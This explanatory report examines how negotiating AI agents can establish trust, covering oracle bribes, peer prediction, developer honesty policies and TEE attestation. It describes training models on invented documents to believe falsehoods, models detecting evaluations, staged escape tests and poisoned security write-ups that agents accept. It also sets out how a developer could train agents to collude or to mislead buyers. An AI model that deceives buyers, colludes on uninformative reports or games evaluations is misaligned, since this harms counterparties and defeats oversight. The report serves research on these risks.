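*Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) classes the bribe as theoretical, and it might fail in practice. Some voters are honest on principle, and large holders would lose money if a scandal reduced the value of their tokens. Voters could also exploit the offer by having just under half of them take the bribe, so that "yes" would still win and everyone would receive at least $100. But strangers would have to agree on who takes the bribe, and each would prefer to be among those receiving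 $105.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

A majority vote penalises anyone who has seen something unusual. Suppose one battery batch in five is bad, and an inspector sees a fault in 40% of bad batches and, by mistake, in 10% of good ones. An inspector who sees a fault should think the batch is as likely to be good as bad. The chance that a second inspector also sees a fault is only 25%, so an inspector paid for agreement earns more by reporting "fine". Even if everyone is honest, 60% of the inspectors of a bad batch see no fault, so the majority is wrong.

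Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed an alternative in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Their method, peer prediction, converts each report into a forecast of what another inspector will report. Here, "fault" becomes a forecast of 25% that the other inspector reports a fault. "Fine" becomes 14%, or exactly one in seven. The payment might be

$1,000 × (1 − (x − f)²),

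where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the other inspector reports a fault and 0 if not. On average, this formula pays most for the forecast that the inspector actually believes. An inspector who has seen a fault expects $812.50 for reporting it and about $801 for hiding it. One who has seen nothing expects about $878 for saying so and $866 for inventing a fault. Honesty pays although nobody ever checks the batch, provided the other inspectors are honest too.

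If all the inspectors always report "fine" instead, each receives about $980, compared with an average of $867 for honest reports. Always reporting "fine" is therefore a second equilibrium that pays better, but the reports contain no information.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), asks for two things: an answer, and an estimate of how many others will give each answer. The answer earns

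ln(actual share of respondents who gave it / share they predicted),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the estimates. A separate score rewards accurate estimates. If batch 81 is bad, 40% of a large group of inspectors report a fault, but they had predicted only about 18%, so "fault" scores about +0.8. "Fine" gets 60% against a predicted 81% and scores −0.3. The less common answer wins because it is more common than people expected, and in this example it is also the true one.

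This form of peer prediction requires the designer to know all the probabilities in the example. The truth serum does not require that knowledge, but it needs many respondents. Both methods assume that the inspectors share a prior and that their observations are independent given the true state of the batch.

Agents that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which violates the independence assumption. Their developer can also train every copy to report "fine", which secures the $980 without any communication. Under the truth serum, a competitor that controls 40% of the agents can have them all report a fault in a good batch while predicting that such reports will be rare. Together with the honest agents' mistakes, this brings fault reports to 46% of the total, more than a bad batch would normally produce.

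Agents from different developers report more independently but are less likely to share a prior, so the payments may no longer favour honesty.

### Comparing the cost of corruption with the gain

A voter with a large bet on the outcome will ignore a few dollars for honesty. Once the true outcome is clear, claims on the losing side cost next to nothing, and someone who can swing the vote can buy them and redeem them for $1 each. Liu and colleagues state the condition for relying on such a vote. If W is the value staked on the question, α the share of it needed to control the result and G the gain from a false outcome, then

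αW ≥ G.

At UMA's 65% threshold, deterring an attack that could gain $1.3 million requires at least $2 million in stake. Liu and colleagues checked 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions, using the total value of open positions to estimate the possible gain. In 24 of them, less than 1%, all the tokens available to vote were together worth too little to meet this requirement, and these are the questions where an attack would be most tempting. The same tokens also back every other question being decided at the same time, so attacking several markets at once could be profitable even if each market passes the test alone.

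The condition assumes that attackers lose everything they staked on the false answer. Under UMA's rules, voters on the winning side lose none of their stake, even if the answer is false. UMA relies instead on the token's price falling after a corrupt vote, and makes holders wait a week before they can withdraw. If the price falls by a share d and the attackers hold a share s of the total stake W, the attack costs them dsW. With $20 million staked, a 10% fall costs attackers who hold 65% of the stake $1.3 million. If they need only 25% because other voters follow them, the cost is $500,000, and a successful P + epsilon bribe would cost almost nothing. Nobody knows d in advance. *SoK* adds that each successful attack may lower the price, making the next one cheaper.

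Liu and colleagues propose adding a reviewer above the voters. The reviewer could confiscate the stake behind a false answer and use it to compensate the victims, but could not reverse the result. In their simulation, which used past markets and assumed that checking an answer costs a voter about $1, rewards of $120 or less attracted enough voters for 99% of the questions that had sufficient stake. The trust anchor would then be the reviewer instead of the token holders. Liu and colleagues assume that someone reports every corrupt vote and that the reviewer always rules correctly. They exclude ambiguous questions, such as the one about the suit, which have no correct answer to enforce.

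For a refund of $150,000, the condition requires about $231,000 in stake. But the manufacturer might gain much more than the refund from a ruling of "no serious incident", for instance by avoiding a recall, and the two agents should base the stake on that larger gain. They can also remove much of the need for a vote by replacing "serious" with a criterion that leaves a record, such as any call-out of the fire service.

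## Honesty policies for AI systems whose inputs others control

A fire service call-out leaves a record, but an agent that looks up that record sees only what its operator's machines return. The operator writes the agent's instructions, can edit the notes the agent keeps between sessions, and can replace the pages it opens. As a result, even an honest agent may report something false.

The developer can go further and change what the model believes before the agent starts work. For example, it can train the model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false statement as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that this training shifted models' beliefs even when every document began with a warning that its contents were false. The warnings weakened the belief only when the statement was egregiously false.

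Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, built a more flexible version. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to treat anything inside a "facts" tag in its prompt as its own knowledge, then tested it on false facts not used in training. Before training, 9% of its answers to simple questions relied on the false fact without attributing it to the prompt. Training on ten thousand facts raised this to 86%. The belief was fairly shallow, since when challenged, the model abandoned it more often than models trained on that one fact did. But measurements of its internal activity showed no sign that it represented the fact as false.

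Sutradhar and Roger's technique is meant to make safety tests more realistic, but a developer could also use it to build a selling agent that believes whatever test result its operator types in.

### Why a true message may look like a test

Developers routinely test how models behave in invented situations. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and act, mentions tests in artificial scenarios that would be too dangerous to run for real. It also warns that Claude may be the target of deliberate deception, which can be hard to detect within a single conversation. Anthropic hopes to find ways to help Claude "trust us when it counts".

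Testing a model with fake messages makes real ones less credible. Suppose a developer stages nine fake offers for every real one, and the model cannot tell them apart. When a real offer arrives, the model should give it a 10% chance of being real.

Models can tell tests from real use fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and would still put about one such pair in nine in the wrong order. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

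An agent busy with a task may notice less than these models did, because Li and colleagues asked them directly. The answers also depended on which model had written the transcript, mainly because of its style. A real message can therefore look invented just because of its phrasing.

### Finnveden's three promises

Lukas Finnveden proposed a way for developers to make themselves believable in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. The typical case is a company that suspects one of its AIs of having goals of its own, and offers to pay it for evidence of this. The AI has good reason to think that the offer is one more experiment and that the payment will never arrive. Finnveden suggests three promises, which a company could make separately or together:

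1. The company lists the kinds of deal in which it may one day need the AI's trust. It does not lie in those situations, and it does not stage fake versions of them.
2. The company chooses a particular string of characters, the "honesty string", and never lies to an AI in a conversation that contains it.
3. If an AI helps the company at a cost to itself, the company later makes up for the loss, above all if it had deceived the AI. An AI that believes this can act as if the offer were honest.

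All three policies permit most safety tests. For example, the company may still give the AI a fake opportunity to escape or seize power, because nobody needs the AI to trust such a scenario.

Finnveden also assesses past experiments against the first promise. An experiment in a study of "sleeper agents" would have broken it, because the researchers did nothing for the model even when it confessed. In another experiment, researchers offered Claude a deal in return for revealing that it objected to its training, and they kept their main commitments. Finnveden calls this a good precedent, although the prompt contained false information about how Anthropic trains its models.

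### Forethought's draft policy

In May 2026 the research organisation Forethought published *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, which turns these ideas into company rules for an imaginary developer called MAGMA. It is a rough note, written after a few days' thought.

A pair of tags marks the beginning and end of each statement that MAGMA vouches for. Staff may not intentionally lie to an AI or otherwise deceive it between the tags, but an employee who passes on a false laboratory report in good faith does not break this rule.

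MAGMA would use the tags rarely, so their absence is not a sign of deception. Outside the tags, it may still run experiments with false information. But it must make sure its ordinary models know the policy, and it may not make deceptive offers of cooperation to versions that don't know it.

The rule about tagged statements has two exceptions. False statements may appear between tags in pretraining data, since the data will include internet discussions of the tags. MAGMA may also test a model on tagged lies if the model has to withstand every possible input and MAGMA cannot filter the tags out, but it must first train that model not to expect tagged statements to be true.

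Only designated administrators may use the tags. Software removes the tags, and strings that look like them, from anything customers and internal tools send to the model. MAGMA logs every authorised use and every unauthorised use it discovers. A compliance officer reviews the log each quarter and publishes a report. The policy protects whistleblowers. Forethought also suggests that MAGMA could sign a contract to pay penalties for violations.

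These checks mostly depend on MAGMA's own staff. The compliance officer works for the company, and if the company concealed a use of the tags, that use would not be in the log. An outside auditor with access to the log and the filtering software would be a better trust anchor.

The AI can check very little itself. MAGMA could keep the tags secret and publish only their hash, so that outsiders could not misuse the tags and the model could check them against the hash. But a language model cannot easily compute a hash without calling a tool, and MAGMA could fake the tool's answer. Finnveden found the same difficulty with cryptographic keys. An attestation from protected hardware would also reach the model through a channel that MAGMA controls.

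Finnveden and Forethought therefore hope that the public record will help. If a company announces its policy early and people argue about it online, later models will be trained on those arguments. A company could fake such a record, but an advanced model might recognise that the discussions are real, or think it unlikely that anyone would bother to fake them.

### What carries over to two companies' agents

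Both proposals are about people being honest with AIs, and neither governs what an AI tells anyone else. A developer could keep every promise to its selling agent and still train it to mislead buyers.

Some of the ideas are still useful between companies. A seller could mark the few claims it fully stands behind, log them, and let an auditor publish how many proved false. The buyer would then know what standard the seller had accepted and how well the seller had met it.

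Compensation carries over best because companies already offer it through warranties. Forethought points out that no law protects an AI system from fraud, but the buyer's company can sue. Payment can't undo the harm from a fire, but if the manufacturer promises to cover the buyer's losses and has the money to do so, the buying agent can accept the batch with much less certainty.

The tags themselves would not work for the seller, because they rely on one company both training the model and controlling its inputs, and the seller does neither for the buyer's model. Anyone could type the tags into a message, so the seller would need a digital signature instead. MAGMA's own tag filter would also interfere, because it removes tags that other organisations have shared with MAGMA as well as its own.

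The buying agent has one advantage over MAGMA's model because its own company runs the tool it needs to check a signature, and that company wants the right answer.

The battery manufacturer is an operator, not a developer. If the selling agent's developer had adopted the draft, the developer's filter would remove the tags from anything the manufacturer typed. The selling agent could then infer that its developer did not vouch for the test record, but it could not tell whether the record was true.

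The exception for testing would probably apply to both agents. Finnveden accepts that a developer may have to choose, for each model, between testing it on every plausible lie and being able to speak to it credibly. An agent that negotiates with strangers will encounter many kinds of lies, so its developer has a strong reason to choose testing.

### The cost of a false world

An agent with enough freedom might not need anyone to promise to be honest with it. Suppose it works for months on the open internet, reads the news, writes to laboratories, and compares invoices with deliveries. To deceive it completely, someone would have to invent everything it sees and keep it all consistent, which at some point takes more effort than telling the truth.

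Replies to *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, give examples of how a fabrication can fail. The AI could ask for a particular outsider to broker the deal, one whose writing style it knows from training. People who fake a contract usually haven't worked through drafting one, so they don't know which missing terms would expose the fake. One reply cites a test in which the word "the" in an instruction about reading emails was enough to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspicious.

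However, a deceiver rarely needs to fake everything the AI sees. To sell a failed batch, the manufacturer can falsify one line in one record and leave the rest true. The laboratory exists, the delivery dates match, and the staff named on the certificate really work there. An AI that can search the internet may be no safer. Redwood Research describes a dedicated attacker who pauses the AI whenever it looks something up and then writes a page to match the query. The amount of work this takes depends on how many pages the AI opens, not on the size of the internet.

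That attack requires control of the agent's connection. The manufacturer controls its selling agent's connection, so even a careful and sincere selling agent adds little to the evidence. It does not control the connection of the buying agent, which runs on the buyer's machines. The buying agent can therefore rely on the cost argument, but only for sources that the manufacturer cannot write to. Proofs of where data came from can extend this to pages the selling agent fetched.

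### If dishonest sellers copy every honest offer

The LessWrong essay itself argues that honest offers are hopeless. It imagines a company that wants to promise its AI some equity, payable in ten years if the AI has worked as instructed. The argument has four premises:

1. For every honest offer, there is a deceptive one that the AI cannot tell from it.
2. The AI will behave the same way in response to either.
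3. The deceptive offer is cheaper, because the company never pays.
4. If two offers lead to the same behaviour, the company should choose the cheaper one.

A rational company therefore never makes the honest offer. An AI that can work this out will not believe any offer, so the deceptive one fails too. The company and the AI both lose a deal that would have benefited them.

The same reasoning applies to batch 81. If a perfect forgery costs less than a real test, a certificate is little better than an unsupported claim, and an honest manufacturer has wasted the money it spent on its test.

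The first premise fails if an honest seller can do something that a dishonest one cannot cheaply imitate. For example, letting the buyer's laboratory choose and test a few cells costs an honest seller little, but a seller with a bad batch would probably lose the sale. Expense alone is not enough. A certificate on embossed paper does not distinguish the two sellers, because it costs both of them the same.

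Replies to the essay also attack the fourth premise, because it ignores what happens after the deal. Suppose each honest sale earns the manufacturer $10,000, a forged certificate would earn it another $30,000, and after every sale there is an 80% chance that the buyer will order again. Future orders are then worth

$10,000 × 0.8 / 0.2 = $40,000.

If the buyer always discovers a forgery and then leaves, forging costs more than it earns. But if the chance of another order is only 70%, future orders are worth about $23,000 and forging is profitable. Forging is also profitable at 80% if the buyer discovers only half of all forgeries, because the expected loss is then $20,000.

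One reply is that this protection may admittedly be weakest when it matters most. Early deals are usually small, and a good record in them is weak evidence of honesty in larger ones if the relationship will probably end soon after the stakes rise. A dishonest manufacturer could deliver sound cells for a year and then forge the certificate for the largest order.

### Three checks, or one check three times

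How much a check is worth to the buying agent depends on how often a fake would pass it. Suppose the agent thinks at first that the test record is as likely to be fabricated as genuine. It makes three checks. A genuine record always passes, and a fake passes each check 20% of the time. If the checks are independent, the odds of fabrication fall from 1 to 1 to

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 to 1,

and the probability of fabrication is 0.008/1.008, or about 0.8%.

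The agent could get three such checks by opening the laboratory's website at an address it already had, phoning the laboratory on a number from its own directory, and asking the insurer for its copy of the record. Suppose it instead uses the web link, phone number and insurance contact that the seller printed on the certificate. A forger who has prepared one of these has probably prepared all three. A fake then passes all three checks about 20% of the time, so the probability of fabrication is 0.2/1.2, or 17%, the same as after a single check.

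The agent will often be unsure which of these situations it is in. If there is a 10% chance that one party controls all three routes, a fake passes with probability

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.0272.

| Who controls the three routes | Probability of fabrication after three passes |
|---|---|
| Nobody controls more than one | 0.8% |
| 10% chance that one deceiver controls all | 2.6% |
| One deceiver controls all | 17% |

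These differences can determine whether the buyer should buy. In the earlier example, the buyer gained $10,000 from a sound batch and lost $990,000 on an unsafe one. If a genuine record means a sound batch and a fake means an unsafe one, buying after three independent checks gains about $2,100 on average. If there is a 10% chance that the checks are under common control, buying loses about $16,500 on average.

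More checks of the same kind hardly help. Even after a hundred of them, the 10% chance that one deceiver controls every route keeps the probability of fabrication at about 2%. The agent would do better to find one source that the seller cannot have reached.

### What security agents accepted

Agents sometimes skip checks that would expose a false claim. AI security agents, which look for weaknesses in software, often consult other people's published write-ups. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) gave such agents false write-ups and recorded whether they acted on them. The researchers mainly tested two generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus on eleven security puzzles and eleven real vulnerabilities, and repeated some of the tests with models from OpenAI and Google.

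They sort false claims into three levels by what the agent could use to refute them. The right-hand column gives comparable claims about the batteries.

| What could refute the claim | How often agents accepted it | A comparable claim about batch 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Code or settings in front of the agent | Almost never | The laboratory tested forty cells, though the attached data cover twelve |
| The model's general knowledge | It depended on the model | The cells store ten times as much energy as any others on sale |
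| Only facts outside the agent's view, such as how another program behaves when it runs | Almost always | No cell overheated in the laboratory |

The tests on real vulnerabilities followed this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three famous vulnerabilities, where it had plenty of background knowledge. It accepted all seven third-level claims about vulnerabilities that became public after its training. The remaining claim had fooled an earlier model, but Opus 4.6 had enough background knowledge of the software to reject it. Some third-level claims can therefore become second-level claims for a better model, but its training cannot include the result of a test run afterward.

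None of the agents looked for more evidence, though they could have tried to find out exactly which version of a program was running or tested how it behaved.

The near-universal acceptance at the third level is partly true by definition, because Park and colleagues assigned the real vulnerabilities to levels partly by whether the agents had accepted the claims. In some tests they also withheld correct write-ups that would have competed with the false one. The results show how agents behave when no correct source competes with a false one, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The models tested were also older than the best models of late 2026.

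When the researchers told the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it could not, its acceptance of false write-ups on five third-level puzzles fell from 100% to almost nothing. The agent could instead use the source code to solve the puzzle. Comparing several write-ups also helped, but only when at least one was correct and independent of the false one.

The buying agent has no source code to consult. The same instruction might lead it to label "batch 81 passed" as unverified, much as a receiver of Proof-Carrying Messages would, but it still would not know whether the cells are safe. Park and colleagues recommend that an agent in this position look for more evidence or refer the decision to a person. The buyer need not rely on the agent to remember this, because the buyer can set up its payment software to release the money only after the laboratory has answered a query from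 the buyer's own machines.

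## Negotiation inside protected hardware: NDAI zones

A laboratory can answer a question about batch 81 without revealing anything the seller could have sold. That changes when the information itself is for sale. Suppose the manufacturer has also developed a recipe for an electrolyte that keeps cells from overheating, and the buyer wants its other suppliers to use it. The buying agent cannot tell what the recipe is worth without reading it, but once the agent has read it, the buyer no longer needs to pay.

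### Arrow's disclosure problem

The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let sailors find their longitude. After Harrison showed the clock to the officials in charge of the reward, they kept changing the conditions for paying it, and he waited forty years for his money.

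A patent or a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) gives the seller a right to sue, but the seller has to discover the misuse and prove it. Zero-knowledge proofs solve only part of the problem. The manufacturer could prove that its recipe has a certain property, but the buyer would have to think of every property that matters. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who asks for proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, expects a forklift and receives an elephant. The proof may also reveal too much, since a rival can save years of work just by learning that something is possible.

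This problem would go away if the buyer could forget what it had inspected. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an American agent in Moscow who wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB won't pay before checking the list, but once it has read the names, it has no reason to pay. They could trade if the seller could watch the KGB's officer take a pill that would erase the names from his memory unless he bought them. No such pill exists for people, but a program can delete what it has read. The seller still needs some assurance that nobody kept a copy.

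### Why the seller reveals nothing

Stephenson and colleagues put the problem into a small model. Let ω be the value of the recipe if the buyer invests in it. The seller discloses a part of it worth d, and can earn a fraction α₀ of the value of whatever it keeps to itself. If the buyer pays a price P for what it has seen, the two sides end up with

seller: P + α₀(ω − d), buyer: d − P.

If the buyer uses the disclosed part without paying, they end up with

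seller: α₀(ω − d), buyer: d.

Whatever the price P, the buyer is better off by P if it doesn't pay. The seller foresees this and expects every dollar's worth of disclosure to cost it α₀ dollars and bring in nothing, so it discloses nothing.

Suppose the recipe is worth $10 million with the buyer's investment and $4 million without it, so α₀ is 0.4. A seller that discloses half ends up with $2 million, while one that stays silent keeps $4 million. The seller therefore stays silent, and neither side gets the $6 million that the investment would have added. In the disclosure games between buyers and sellers, silence lowered the price, so sellers hurried to show their evidence, but the buyer in those games still had to pay for the goods after seeing the certificate.

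The model leaves out lawsuits and reputation, which protect some sellers. But Stephenson and colleagues cite a study of 1,600 start-ups suggesting that many founders and investors still never reach a deal when the founder fears being copied.

### Bargaining in a program that forgets

Two AI agents can negotiate inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) calls this an NDAI zone, a name that combines NDA and AI.

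1. The two companies agree on a program and load it into a TEE, with one agent for each side.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the recipe.
3. The selling agent shows the buying agent the recipe, and they bargain.
4. If both accept a price, the program releases the recipe to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
5. If either refuses, or time runs out, the program deletes everything and reports only that there was no deal.

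The buyer can no longer take the recipe without paying. Stephenson and colleagues assume that each side gets what it would have had without a deal and that they split the remaining gain equally. The price is then

P = α₀ω + ½(ω − α₀ω) = ω(1 + α₀)/2,

which is $7 million for the recipe. Each side gains $3 million compared with no deal. The price rises with the value disclosed, so the seller now wants to disclose everything.

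The agents can make fairly large mistakes before the arrangement stops being worthwhile, because the selling agent rejects any offer that is too low and a budget cap limits how much the buying agent can overpay. Suppose inventions are worth anything up to $10 million, the seller's share is 60%, and the buying agent misses the right price by a random amount. Without a budget cap, the buyer loses money on average once the errors can exceed $4 million in either direction. With a cap of $6 million, the highest price any invention should fetch, the errors can reach $6 million before this happens.

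The model also assumes that the buying agent can tell what the recipe is worth, which is less plausible. The agent can read the recipe, but it can't build a cell and test it by overcharging it. The TEE would keep the manufacturer's test data confidential, but it wouldn't detect that the data were invented. The companies could put the payment in escrow until somebody has made and tested the cells. An independent laboratory would have to do this, because the buyer's own laboratory would give the buyer the recipe and a reason to report that it failed.

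Even a failed session can reveal information through its length. The buyer could instruct its agent to leave at once if the recipe contains a certain compound and otherwise to haggle until time runs out. The buyer would then learn whether the recipe contains the compound without paying. To prevent this, the program should report every failure at the same fixed time.

### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

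TEEs are not perfectly secure, and the company that runs one may be tempted to break into it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among machines run by different providers, so that any k of them can reconstruct it but fewer learn nothing. Let pₖ be the probability that somebody catches k providers who collude, and C the penalty for each. The providers have no reason to steal the secret if

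(1 − pₖ) × ω/k ≤ pₖ × C,

which means that ω can be at most k × pₖ × C / (1 − pₖ).

In their example, three of five providers must collude. The chance of catching a lone thief is only 0.5%, but larger conspiracies are easier to notice, so they assume

p₃ = 1 − 0.995⁹ ≈ 4.4%.

The secret can then be worth up to 0.138 times the penalty. They put the penalty at $7.5 billion, one provider's share of the industry's estimated future profits, which gives a limit of about $1 billion. They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result depends heavily on them. The first row below is their estimate, and the others apply the same formula to different cases.

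| Who would have to steal the secret | Largest secret that is safe |
|---|---|
| Three providers, with larger conspiracies easier to notice | About $1 billion |
| Three providers, with no extra risk from conspiring | About $340 million |
| One provider | About $38 million |
| One company that would lose $50 million if caught | About $250,000 |

By this estimate, a $10 million recipe is safe with a large cloud provider but not on the buyer's own machine. The first two rows also require that no machine holds the whole secret. A language model that reads the recipe in one TEE breaks that condition, unless several machines run the model jointly on encrypted pieces, which is far slower.

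### Remote attestation, step by step

Before the seller sends its recipe, it needs evidence that the agreed program is running in a real TEE, which remote attestation provides. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how this works on AMD's server chips, and Intel's version differs mainly in details. AMD's system protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others.

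1. The measurement: a small separate processor on the chip hashes the program piece by piece as it loads. Each hash includes the previous one, so any change to the contents or their order changes the final value.
2. The hardware key: AMD fuses secrets into each chip during manufacture. The chip derives a signing key from these secrets and from the version of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it.
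3. The report: the chip signs a report containing the measurement, the firmware version and 64 bytes that the program chooses. The program uses those bytes for a hash of its own public encryption key and a one-time number from the seller.
4. The maker's certificate: AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key of this particular chip.
5. The other party's check: the seller's software follows the certificates back to a copy of AMD's root key that it already held. It makes sure that AMD has not revoked any of them, verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one. It also confirms the one-time number and rejects old firmware or a program running in debugging mode.

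If everything matches, the seller encrypts the recipe so that only the attested program can read it. The buyer runs the same check before it sends its budget.

Each company builds the program itself from the same source code and computes the measurement it should expect. The builds must match byte for byte, since even a different timestamp would change the measurement.

The host can copy the encrypted memory, but the key never leaves the chip, so the copies stay unreadable as long as the hardware's protections work. The host can also switch the machine off at any time, so the program must secure the payment before it releases the recipe. Otherwise, a buyer hosting the machine could take the recipe and cut the power before the payment goes through.

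The seller still has several trust anchors:

- AMD, for sound chips and firmware and for keeping its root keys safe
- whoever has physical possession of the machine, for not tampering with it
- the program, which may have bugs or may keep a hidden copy
- the cryptographic methods themselves.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it deletes anything, so somebody has to read the source code to check. The measurement also leaves out whatever the program loads after starting, so if it downloads its language model later, proving which model took part requires further steps.

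### How ten models reacted to the evidence

A language model cannot detect what hardware it is running on. Its only information about the hardware comes from its text input, which may include a claim that it is inside a TEE. Bottazzi and Park tested how such claims affect what a selling agent reveals.

A buying agent asked the selling agent about its invention. The researchers ran each combination of ten models, ten inventions and four conditions five times, for 2,000 runs. In two of the conditions the selling agent could call a tool that reported whether attestation had passed. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

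| What the selling agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It is in a TEE | 0.445 |
| It is in a TEE, and attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It is in a TEE, but attestation failed | 0.091 |

Most of the increase in disclosure came from the unsupported claim. A passed attestation added only 0.023 on average, but its effect varied widely between models. Disclosure rose in seven models, most of all in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.237 to 0.640. It fell in the other three, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.569 to 0.163, and GPT-4o, by 0.531. A failed attestation reduced disclosure in every model, by 40% in Claude Opus 4.6 and by 99% in Grok 4.

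Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can detect danger signals but cannot reliably verify safety. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. None of the runs used a real TEE or real attestation, so the models that shared more were acting on false information. A wary model might reasonably ignore a tool that returns "true", since its operator could have faked the answer.

Disclosure is also an imperfect proxy for belief here. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.126 and 0.250 in all four conditions, which may mean that it doubted the claims or that it is reluctant to reveal an invention to a stranger. Claude Opus 4.6 also did the scoring, so it graded its own replies. By late 2026 the leading developers had released newer models, which may react differently.

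Bottazzi and Park came to this question through an earlier trial in which language models played Diplomacy, a board game where players negotiate alliances and often betray them. In one version, the players could talk in an NDAI zone, which would keep their plans secret if they failed to reach a pact. The researchers expected more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. Bottazzi and Park give no figures for the trial, but they suspect that the models did not understand that their talks were protected. Another possible explanation is that a player that leaves no record of failed talks is harder to hold to account, which may make it a less attractive ally.

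### Whether a model should judge attestation

The checks on an attestation report have definite answers, since a signature is either valid or invalid and two measurements either match or differ. Ordinary software can run these checks in a few milliseconds and gives the same answer every time, and no argument from the other agent can change the result. A language model receives that result as text, alongside whatever the other agent has written, and Bottazzi and Park's results show that it may respond unpredictably.

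The seller should therefore run the check with its own software on its own machines, and have that software release the recipe to the selling agent only if the report passes. If the report fails, the agent never receives the recipe, so it can't be tricked into revealing it.

This protects the secret but does not ensure a deal. Once the recipe is in the TEE, the selling agent may still disclose too little and lose the sale. The seller can tell its agent that the check has passed, but the agent receives this only as a claim in text. In the experiment, such a claim raised average disclosure only to 0.445. Bottazzi and Park suggest further training or a study of the models' internal workings. It would be simpler for the program to give the buying agent the whole recipe as a file and leave the selling agent to negotiate the price. Full disclosure is also the seller's best choice in Stephenson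 and colleagues' model.

Showing the attestation result to the model as well could provide a second barrier if somebody had set up the software wrongly, since all ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation. But the model should only be able to stop a disclosure, never to approve one that the software has refused. A model could also read the program's source code before the negotiation to check whether it deletes the recipe.

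### Physical attacks since 2025

AMD's design assumes that the host's software may be hostile but that the host will not physically tamper with the running machine. Asad and colleagues note that in a cloud the same company usually controls both the software and the machine, so customers have to trust it not to tamper with the hardware even though they distrust its software.

In 2025 researchers showed that such tampering is cheaper than many people had thought. Two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, defeated Intel's SGX, one kind of TEE, with a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Both worked on an older type of memory, but in October a third attack, TEE.fail, extended the method to the current type. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. Ars Technica's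 *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* adds that TEE.fail defeats the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors, which run most language models.

All three attacks exploit the way these chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repetitions and infer the original data. A fix would require new hardware. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that Intel once sold a version of SGX that resisted such attacks but discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

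*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that doesn't need to read the memory. It uses a small custom-built board to make some writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The memory is encrypted, but the encryption doesn't show whether the data is current. De Meulemeester and colleagues used the attack to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX, the successor to SGX. The attacker must also control the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), but a company that owns the machine already has that control.

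Some attacks need no device. *Mior* (2026) describes how the host's software alone could read a protected AMD machine's memory and forge its attestation reports, and *SKYFALL* describes another way for privileged software to extract data from such machines. AMD's design is supposed to prevent both attacks.

AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigation. Intel also kept its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope in its own *TEE.fail* (2025). This position is consistent with what both companies had promised, and it is reasonable for a customer renting space in a guarded data centre. AMD has also made some attacks harder. Its current firmware checks for one kind of memory tampering at startup, and the attestation report shows whether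 the check was completed.

### When one party owns the machine

The makers' position gives the battery seller little reassurance if the TEE is in the buyer's own server room, where the buyer can open the machine, attach a device and take as long as it needs. If the buyer extracts an attestation key, it can sign a report for the agreed program while running a different one on an unprotected computer. The seller's software will find a genuine certificate, a valid signature and the right measurement, and will send the recipe.

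Moving the TEE to the seller's premises puts the buyer at risk instead. The seller could read the buyer's budget and the most the buyer's agent may pay, then demand that amount.

A cloud provider that neither side controls could host the machine, but the agents would then need evidence that the machine is really there, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't supply it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) observed, before TEE.fail appeared, that attestation doesn't cover the environment in which a machine operates. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a related weakness that lets an attacker divert a connection so that the client verifies one server but sends its data to another. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented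 this.

Several schemes are now designed to show who holds a machine. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that owns the machine signs a certificate containing the chip's unique identifier, and the verifier checks that the attestation comes from the same chip. A key stolen from a different machine fails this check, because the maker's certificate ties that key to the other chip's identifier. The check took about five milliseconds in tests. Sakurai argues that it also removes most of the danger from diverted connections, since the data can then reach only another guarded machine running the same program.

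| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
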